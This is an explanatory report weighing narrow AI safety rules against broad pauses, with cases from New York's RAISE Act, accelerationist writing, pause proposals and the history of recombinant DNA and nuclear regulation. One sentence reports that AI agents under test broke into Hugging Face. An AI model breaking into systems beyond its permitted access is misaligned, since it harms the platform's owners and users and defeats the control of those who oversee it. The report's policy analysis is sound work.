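# Can AI Risk Be Reduced Without Halting Technology in General?

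## The question and how each case will be judged

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system causes, or helps someone cause, deaths on a large scale or a loss of human control over AI. Proposals for lowering that risk range from published safety plans for a handful of systems to a worldwide halt in AI development. Critics often answer that such policies amount to opposing technological progress, or will turn into that. Many of these critics hold some form of accelerationism, the view that technology, especially AI, should advance as fast as possible and that attempts to slow it do more harm than good. They warn of technological stasis, a lasting halt or near-halt to progress across many fields. Whether this criticism is fair depends on whether people can reduce AI risk while leaving the rest of technology alone.

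In November 2025 critics made the charge against a narrow bill in New York. The state legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by more than $100 million from AI investors and executives, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a state assembly member, had co-sponsored the bill and was running for Congress. The fund's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, said that such state laws "would slow American progress" and help China win the race for AI leadership, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025), a repost of a CNBC report. Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science, replied that people were "telling on themselves" if they were scared of regulators who understood their business.

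The text being criticized, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered only models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing, and models derived from them at a computing cost of more than $5 million. Developers who had spent more than a set amount had to publish a safety protocol, keep records of their tests and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. They could not release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by an AI model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Universities doing academic research were exempt.

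Very few models met that description. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, keeps a database of more than 3,700 models. In mid-2025 it could identify 33 trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's figure. Only two of these had an estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Hochul signed the act that December, and the legislature replaced its text with a lighter version in 2026. Bores lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same act (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Neither of them opposed the law, so the result is weak evidence of who was right.

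### Basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers usually use training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about three thousand years to reach 10^26 operations, so developers run many thousands of chips at once. Compute is a fair but rough proxy for capability. Models trained with more of it tend to score higher on tests of ability, but when Epoch AI uses test scores to estimate the training compute of models whose developers publish few details, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, according to its own check.

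An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The New York bill of 2025 required developers to describe how they would test whether someone could misuse a model or the model could evade its developer's or user's control. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers set safeguards or a halt when a model reaches it. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, leaves it to large developers to define these thresholds and explain what they will do when a model crosses one. A developer can calculate a training run's compute before it starts, but has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed a capability threshold, and a poor test can give the wrong answer.

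A pause stops the training or release of some class of AI systems, either for a fixed time or until a specified event or finding, called the exit condition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a pause in September 2026. Their bill would stop advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill would also ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The New York act is near the other end of the range. It is a targeted measure, meaning a rule limited to a named danger and to the few systems or actors that could cause it.

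### Three claims inside one charge

The claim that "safety means stasis" can be about intent, consequences or efficacy. Each version needs its own evidence, and a critic can be wrong about one and right about another.

The claim about intent is that advocates of AI safety want to stop progress. Moffatt and Vlasto made it when they launched their fund, describing "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" in a statement that Fortune (2025) reprinted. The main evidence is what advocates write, which bills they support and what they leave out of them. Their assurances count for less. The RAISE Act's state senate sponsor said in a New York State Senate press release that it "ensures AI can flourish", but a sponsor would say that in any case. The Act's spending floor and exemption for universities are better evidence, since someone who wanted to stop AI would have had no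 reason to write them. Support for narrow rules also comes from people not suspected of hostility to business. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Sanders and Casar do say they want to stop advanced AI, but that is much narrower than stopping technology in general.

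Accelerationists complain that their opponents treat them the same way. In a discussion at Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, one reader who opposed most current AI safety proposals wrote that they did not know "who these people are who want no safety at all". The reader objected to too much safety too early, and to the wrong kind of safety measures.

The claim about consequences is that narrow measures grow into broad ones whatever their drafters want. Testing it requires a record of what happened to earlier rules. The best-known mechanism is the regulatory ratchet, the tendency of safety rules to tighten after each scare and rarely loosen. A rule can also widen while its text stays the same. A fixed compute threshold that covers only frontier models in one year will cover a good part of the industry a few years later, unless someone raises it. Epoch AI's *How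 many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with the 2030 figure ranging from 61 under its most cautious assumptions to 528 under its boldest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projected between 103 and 306 models above the European Union AI Act's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

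New York's legislators partly addressed this. Under the 2025 text, a training run had to pass the cost test as well as the compute test. As chips improve, the same number of operations costs less, so some later models would no longer have been covered. The 2026 text has no cost test for models and instead reserves the heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The number of models above the compute threshold can then rise steeply while the number of companies with those duties rises much more slowly. The revision also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. That loosened the law, which is the opposite of a ratchet, but it happened before any scare that could have prompted legislators to tighten it.

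The claim about efficacy is that only broad measures would reduce the risk, so narrow ones are useless or a first step towards something larger. Some of the most worried people in the debate agree with accelerationists on this point. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and should ideally tell everyone else to stop too. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause but objects to a campaign centred on getting people to stop unilaterally. They disagree about how to bring about a stop, but neither offers published safety plans as the remedy. If they are right about the danger, a law like New York's does little to reduce it. The evidence that would settle this is mostly technical, including whether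 evaluations catch dangerous abilities in time, whether models below the thresholds are safe, and whether a developer outside the rule's reach can do the same damage.

Even if the efficacy claim were fully established, it would show only that reducing AI risk requires halting frontier AI. Most technology is not frontier AI, so this would not prove that reducing the risk requires halting technology in general. But as other fields come to rely on frontier models for their research, halting frontier AI comes closer to halting technology in general.

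### Five questions for every case

Safety measures can differ greatly, so this report asks five questions about each one: how much technology it covers, what triggers it, what ends it, what enforcement it needs, and what harm it does outside its target. For example, a building code and a ban on building both prevent deaths in collapsing houses, but they differ on all five.

| Question | Building code | Ban on building |
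|---|---|---|
| How much does it cover? | Features that bear on safety, such as fire exits and load-bearing walls | All construction |
| What triggers it? | An application to build | Any attempt to build |
| What ends it? | For each building, a passed inspection | Repeal, and nothing else |
| What enforcement does it need? | Local inspectors who can refuse a certificate | A watch on every plot of land, and penalties harsh enough to deter secret building |
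| What does it cost outside its target? | Some money and delay on sound buildings | A housing shortage, and more years of use for old and less safe houses |

A safety code can come close to a ban if a permit takes ten years to arrive, so each case has to be judged on how the rule works in practice as well as on its wording. The Roots of Progress newsletter drew this distinction for nuclear power. It described containment structures and other safety engineering as very good, and as part of the reason the accident at Three Mile Island caused no casualties. It identified the mistake as a system of review and approval in which the regulator had no incentive to balance costs against benefits.

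Which AI systems a rule covers depends on its definitions, and a definition meant for future systems may also cover present ones. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. Coverage also depends on what triggers the rule. A compute threshold applies to harmless and dangerous models alike, while a capability threshold can exempt the harmless ones but relies on tests to identify them.

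The New York bill of 2025 had no expiry date. That is a modest defect in a duty to publish and report, because development continues in the meantime, but the lack of an end date matters much more for a halt. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, until there are better ideas about regulation and about alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the Sanders-Casar bill because its ban was permanent and unilateral. An exit condition can also be so demanding that it is never met. If everyone stops until alignment is guaranteed, the sceptical reader at Roots of Progress wrote, "we will never proceed".

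Broader rules tend to involve more enforcement. New York's attorney general can enforce the RAISE Act with civil suits against a few large, well-known companies. Marcus quoted a summary of the Sanders-Casar bill that mentions 20 years in prison. A worldwide limit would need some way to find out what happens in other countries' data centres.

### The safe stasis fallacy

The harms outside the target include those of technological stagnation, which are easy to overlook because nobody appears to cause them. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, calls this oversight the "safe stasis fallacy", the assumption that society will stay as it is if technology does. In *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post addressed to people worried about AI, Manheim credits the idea to the writer Anslow, who described a "propensity to treat technological stagnation as safer than technological acceleration".

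Manheim's main example is the movement against nuclear power. Its members were not campaigning for coal, but the pressure for economic growth continued, so delaying reactors led to more coal-burning rather than less power use. To that extent, the movement damaged the environment. Similarly, if AI progress stopped today, people would still use existing models to produce disinformation, and companies would still find new ways to automate work with them. Society would have those harms without the productivity gains from better models, which could have paid for remedies such as a universal basic income.

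It does not follow that acceleration is safer. Manheim says that the perils of stasis are not necessarily greater than those of progress, and calls the choice a "risk-risk tradeoff", in which someone has to estimate the dangers of each course. A person can accept all of this and still favour racing ahead, changing the order in which technologies arrive, or shutting down AI development. The AI examples are also limited to harms from systems that already exist, whereas the case for a pause rests on models that nobody has trained yet. A pause could prevent harms from those models even if it did nothing about present harms.

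A reader of the post who had worked on regulation in both the nuclear and AI industries raised other difficulties. The reader thought the comparison was poor because public hostility had produced the strict regulation that made nuclear power so safe, and because governments can control reactors through licences, materials and capital in ways they can't control AI. Manheim answered that the two industries need not be alike for the same error of reasoning to occur in both. The reader also thought technical progress was inevitable and doubted that anyone could make a pause work. Manheim replied that the anti-nuclear campaign seemed to have stopped exactly that kind of progress.

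Another reader worried about who would use the argument. Fossil fuel companies promise cleaner fuels while they continue to pollute, and no one can prove that a future version of a harmful product won't fix the harm. This reader would judge companies by where they spend their money. Developing a sustainable fuel on the side is very different from moving all of a company's resources to it, and the reader suspected that Manheim would see the same difference between work on AI safety and AI development in general.

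## What accelerationists attack and what safety advocates propose

Since at least 2022, accelerationists have accused safety advocates of wanting to stop progress. Both sides have published a great deal since then, so readers can compare the accusation with what safety advocates have asked for.

The most famous version of the accelerationist argument is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). Andreessen argues that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He says only technology can sustain growth, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He also expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and many other causes. He concludes that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

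Under the heading "The Enemy", Andreessen says that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "de-growth". He also counts the Precautionary Principle as an enemy. This is the idea that innovators should show that a technology is safe before using it, and Andreessen thinks it would have prevented nearly all progress since fire.

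These ideas have little in common. Supporters of de-growth want rich economies to produce less, while airlines and insurers practise risk management every day. Existential risk is the danger of human extinction or permanent ruin, and someone who fears that AI could cause it may want more of almost every other technology. Andreessen quotes no AI safety proposal in the manifesto and names no organisation that has made one, so he gives no evidence that safety advocates share the aims of de-growth. His list of "patron saints" even includes Bertrand Russell, who campaigned for years against nuclear weapons.

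In 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*, a journalist replied that Andreessen was "fighting a strawman" and expressed a love of hammers, indoor plumbing and the Nintendo Switch. But the headline is inaccurate too, because Andreessen was writing about deaths he attributed to slowing AI, and a regulation that didn't slow AI wouldn't cause them.

### Effective accelerationism

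The first two patron saints on Andreessen's list are the pseudonymous Twitter users Beff Jezos and bayeslord, leading voices of effective accelerationism (e/acc). Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name is a joke about effective altruism. "We decided to troll them a bit", Beff said in a discussion transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of the people working on AI risk came from it.

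In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff starts from physics, arguing that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up energy, and that this tendency produced life, intelligence and capitalism. On this view, a market is a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whoever uses them well, and it needs variety to adapt. Beff argues that regulators tend to remove that variety because they rely on simple models of a chaotic system. The essay therefore concludes that society should let the market find uses for each new technology, and warns against trying to keep civilisation "in a static equilibrium".

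Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help the process along. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe", Beff's phrase, is for her nutrients to return to the soil. It is also unclear why the movement needs to campaign against the people trying to stop it, since an e/acc manifesto quoted in Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* describes the engine of technocapitalism as something that "cannot be stopped".

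Beff and Andreessen also disagree about the issue that worries safety advocates most. Beff has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expects intelligence to move into non-biological forms. Andreessen insists that people will always be the masters of technology. Between the two, safety advocates would choose Andreessen's future, but they doubt it will come about without effort.

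Many supporters of e/acc probably hold neither theory. In the online discussion *what is up with e acc*, one participant described most of them as apolitical people who like new technology, expect it to lengthen lives, and think a rogue AI is so unlikely that stopping AI would be like banning penicillin. Another replied that many of them, Beff included, care more about AI as humanity's successor.

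### The case from the cost of delay

Some accelerationists address a more careful argument to effective altruists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* argues that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, because extinction would rule out an enormous number of future lives, more than 10^23 by some estimates. With that many lives at stake, even a tiny reduction in the risk outweighs billions of lives saved by faster progress.

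Accelerationists reply that this reasoning suits an asteroid better than AI. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and might build a civilisation of their own. That would be a catastrophe for the eight billion people now alive, but it would not end intelligent life. If the very long-term effects of delay are also impossible to predict, the comparison should be between the people AI might kill and the people it might save.

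Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts and how much it reduces the risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, an assumption generous to accelerationists, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, which is 1% of the world's eight billion people. A year's delay would therefore have to cut the risk by three-quarters of a percentage point to save as many lives as it lost. A one-year delay that cut the risk by ten points would be well worth having, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would lose 600 million lives to save 80 million.

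People who make this argument usually believe that the risk is low and that delay would hardly reduce it. They point out that aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them. However, this method requires someone to survive the failure and fix the fault. Investigators can do this after a plane crash, but they might not be able to after an AI system escapes human control. Some critics also reject the argument's first step, because an AI civilisation might have no conscious experience and so be worth nothing.

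This is a serious argument against a long pause, but it doesn't support the claim about intent. Under this argument, advocates of delay estimate the risk or the benefits of waiting differently, and they could be right.

### What safety advocates ask for

The mildest proposals call for transparency and testing, as in the RAISE Act, which Bores co-sponsored. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, supports rules of this kind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in a 2024 essay that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Amodei has a commercial interest in making AI sound wonderful, but that interest also makes it hard to believe he wants technology to stop.

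Other advocates want a conditional halt. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading company stop its research on new capabilities and define the pause in its own terms. The company would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause. Meanwhile, it would move its staff to alignment and product work, so it would keep selling AI and finding new uses for it.

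A third group wants the whole industry to slow down. In July 2026, senior staff at the biggest AI companies asked the US government to slow development so safety and security could catch up, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported. Amodei made a similar appeal to AI companies that September, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026).

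The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, and the campaign group ControlAI want governments to prohibit superintelligence. Under the Institute's 2025 statement, the prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely, along with strong public support. The Institute also acknowledges in the statement that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity.

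PauseAI, an activist group, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, go furthest, calling for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful general-purpose models. PauseAI says on its website that almost all existing AI would stay legal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder, was less accommodating in a 2023 essay for *Time*. He was willing to consider an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated a shutdown. This position comes closer to what accelerationists fear than most of the documents they attack, because Yudkowsky had no objection to biotechnology itself but would have given up a useful tool for it to simplify the ban.

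Katja Grace (2026), an AI safety researcher, explains the reasoning behind that willingness in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She considers it far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much AI, because she thinks the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little. An accelerationist could fairly cite this as evidence that some advocates would accept considerable collateral damage. But Grace also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about a technology that could do them so much good. She compares the worry that it would last that long to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

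wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, has a reason to doubt this. Much of AI's recent progress comes from rapidly growing investment, and investors who have taken fright may not return. A pause would then probably turn into an "AI winter", a long period of low funding, with progress limited to whatever better chips allow. This is a prediction about markets, and it could come true even if every supporter of the pause wanted it to be short.

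Some who favour a pause would support speeding up if they could not get one. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply by Scott Alexander, one of the best-known supporters of a pause. His first choice is a global pause agreed by governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. If both fail, he wants to keep open a plan in which those companies race ahead and use their lead to work on safety. Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder whose answer to Andreessen became defensive accelerationism, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that this plan is functionally the same as openly trying to win the race, which would make Alexander's last resort a form of accelerationism.

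Funding decisions are better evidence of intent than advocates' writing. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. In March 2025 it launched a $120 million fund to speed up economic growth and scientific progress, partly by supporting work to remove regulatory obstacles to building. An organisation that wanted technological stasis would not launch such a fund. But Coefficient Giving is only one funder, and it doesn't speak for the activists who want a worldwide halt.

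### How opinion has moved

In 2023, AI safety advocates were divided over a pause in AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate that year among people who all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help. They did agree to some extent on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban frontier models, for example those trained with more compute than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and would either leave smaller models alone or regulate them much as the US regulates medicines.

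The mood changed in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* identifies the break-in as the main reason researchers lost their earlier optimism. The staff letter followed in July and Amodei's appeal in September. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander believed by November that effective altruists and rationalists, a neighbouring community with a strong interest in AI risk, had reached a consensus in favour of stopping unilaterally. Alexander was arguing against stopping unilaterally and may have overestimated how popular the idea was.

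Votes on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, suggest the same. Irving's case for unilateral pauses scored 438 and Grace's post scored 398, while wolajacy's case for going ahead scored 10. But wolajacy's post was only days old, and readers also vote for good arguments they disagree with.

Not everyone has moved toward supporting a halt. The post that describes the loss of optimism is by someone who supported a pause and became warier of it after talking to another researcher. Still, "almost nobody wants a halt" is now a poor answer to accelerationists, though it was reasonable in 2023. Safety advocates need to say instead that a halt to frontier AI would leave other technologies alone, which is harder to show.

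Their alliances may make it harder still. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI, include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, along with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Unions have reasons to resist automation that are unrelated to catastrophe, and a law that satisfied the whole coalition might cover much more than frontier models.

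### What researchers and the public want

Grace also led the largest survey of AI researchers. In late 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals answered it. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. When asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Many researchers evidently saw a serious risk without concluding that the field should slow down.

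The American public favored restraint more, though support varied by proposal. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023. It estimated that 70% of the population wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and that 51% would support a pause on some AI research while 25% would oppose it. In July, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 72% of about 1,000 voters preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up.

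In an autumn 2025 poll, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 US adults about more advanced systems. Of those polled, 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That figure includes people who would accept superhuman AI under those conditions, so it does not measure support for a permanent ban. The Institute also had a position to promote. None of these polls included a question about halting technology in general.

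### The money

The campaign funds on both sides are super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and preemption, meaning a national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Its other leading donors include Greg Brockman, who is president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman, who is married to him.

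Public First started a few months later to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. More than a quarter went on the Democratic primary that Bores lost, where Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First, on the safety side, spent about $15 million for him. Both networks then grew cautious. Sledge calculated a few days before the November vote that only 5% of their direct spending had gone on contested general election races, and connected this with public anger about data centres and jobs. Leading the Future's affiliates did spend $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to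 a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night, but they may well have been thinking of their electricity bills, so the results are weak evidence of support for a pause.

The New York primary is more informative about intent. Public First placed its largest bet on the co-author of a law that requires disclosure and allows frontier development to continue, and Leading the Future spent millions to defeat him. Accelerationists explain Anthropic's support differently, arguing that an established company can gain from rules that burden its competitors. Andreessen's manifesto lists regulatory capture, the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain, among its enemies. That explanation fits New York's law poorly, because the law's heavier duties apply only to companies with large revenues and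 not to the small rivals that regulatory capture would be meant to hold back.

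## Earlier technologies: the recombinant DNA moratorium and nuclear regulation

If narrow safety rules tend to grow until they stop a technology, we should see this in the history of older technologies. Critics of AI regulation usually point to nuclear power. The sceptical reader at Roots of Progress blamed "heavy-handed, badly informed regulation" for nearly killing it. Recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, is a counterexample. Scientists halted some of the work in 1974 because they feared it might be dangerous, and resumed most of it the next year. By the end of 1982, American regulators had approved a medicine made with recombinant DNA.

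### The 1974 letter

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA with enzymes, join pieces from different species and insert the result into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They mostly used *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A dangerous gene might therefore spread from a laboratory to the public. Other scientists soon began asking for the plasmids, small loops of DNA, that carried genes into bacteria. Some wanted to insert genes from tumour viruses. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had voluntarily given up that experiment two years earlier, recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY* that he was "really shocked".

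Berg chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee that met at MIT in April 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter the committee published in *Science* on 26 July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

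The halt covered only some recombinant DNA experiments and no other molecular biology. Researchers could still put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, though the committee thought such plans should be "carefully weighed". The committee admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

The halt also had a condition for ending: it would last until scientists had a better estimate of the hazards or adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. To help meet that condition, the committee asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early in 1975. No law backed any of this, and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant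 DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists and some lawyers. They agreed that most of the work should resume. The principle they adopted, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, explained, was that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. They described four levels:

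- **Minimal risk:** laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, and prompt disinfection of contaminated material.
- **Low risk:** also no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, and safety cabinets for work likely to produce a fine spray.
- **Moderate risk:** also gloves, air pressure kept below that outside so that air flows inwards, and bacteria with a reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory.
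- **High risk:** also air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, and bacteria that had passed rigorous tests of their inability to spread.

The weakened bacteria mattered most. Participants expected them to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", which would allow laboratories to relax the physical precautions. For example, the recommendations called for a researcher using well-understood pieces of virus DNA to start in a moderate-risk laboratory, but allowed a move to a low-risk one when safer bacteria became available. The organisers called their risk ratings interim and expected later experience to move them "upward or downward".

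The conference kept a shorter list of experiments to defer, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, with toxin genes, and with batches of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. Most of the work with tumour viruses and antibiotic resistance, which the 1974 letter had halted, could now go ahead under containment. The full halt had lasted about seven months.

In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that were based on the Asilomar principles but stricter in places. Institutions that broke them could lose NIH funding, while private companies followed them voluntarily. The public had played little part until then, and some people were hostile to the research. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months before letting them resume under a local ordinance. Members of Congress introduced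 more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none of them.

The rules on recombinant DNA research tightened at first, then loosened once researchers had tested the hazards. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. NIH scientists also put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The DNA was far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in late 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice.

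Genentech, a young Californian company, and its academic partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978. The Food and Drug Administration approved it in October 1982, a little over eight years after the letter. The guidelines did make some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team had to fly to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to work on the human insulin gene, because the rules required the highest level of containment and few laboratories had it.

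Another reader at Roots of Progress argued that proactive safety work fails because nobody can tell ahead of time what the real risks are. The scientists at Asilomar couldn't tell either, and they overestimated the danger. As a result, some researchers took unnecessary precautions for several years, but the mistake didn't become permanent because the scientists had treated their first estimate as provisional.

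### How the United States licensed reactors

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress thought this dual role made the agency too lenient, so it moved regulation to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The change removed a conflict of interest, but it also left the NRC responsible for the dangers of nuclear power and not for its benefits.

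A company needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it. The regulator could change its requirements in between, and could require "backfits", changes to a plant already licensed or half built. A company might therefore spend ten years and a great deal of money on a reactor without knowing whether it would be allowed to operate, as happened at Shoreham, on Long Island. A commenter on the policy scholar Roger Pielke's article *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* claimed to have been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's project manager for the plant. By this account, the owner had to put up a new building for emergency generators at the end of licensing, after the original manufacturer turned out to have ignored quality rules. The county and the state governor also refused to take part in evacuation planning. The reactor never ran above 5% of its full power, and it ran at that level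 for only two days.

The rule that critics attack most often is ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable". The law sets maximum radiation doses for workers and the public. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that ALARA requires operators who are already below those limits to keep trying to lower doses. The rule rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. Under that model, every further reduction does some good, so only the word "reasonably" limits how far operators must go. Critics say that this limit shifts, because when a plant becomes cheaper to run, its owner can afford more precautions, and those precautions then count as reasonable.

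That criticism is partly right. From 1975 the regulator valued each person-rem avoided (one rem of radiation received by one person) at $1,000 when deciding whether a plant needed more equipment to limit its routine releases. This gave ALARA a stopping point for those releases. But the calculation left out the value of the electricity and the deaths from air pollution if a coal plant supplied it instead. ALARA also applies mainly to routine exposure, while many of the most expensive requirements were meant to prevent accidents.

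Those requirements multiplied during the 1970s. Pielke cites the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, who counted 21 regulatory guides on acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. Some of the new rules were responses to real failures. In 1975, for example, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned a room full of cables. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the fire gave some justification for the rules that followed.

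### What happened to costs

The US Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) compares utilities' expected and actual spending on 75 reactors. The costs below are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity. They are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if the plant were built in a single night.

| Construction began | Reactors | Expected cost | Actual cost | Expected months | Actual months |
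|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 74 | 112 |

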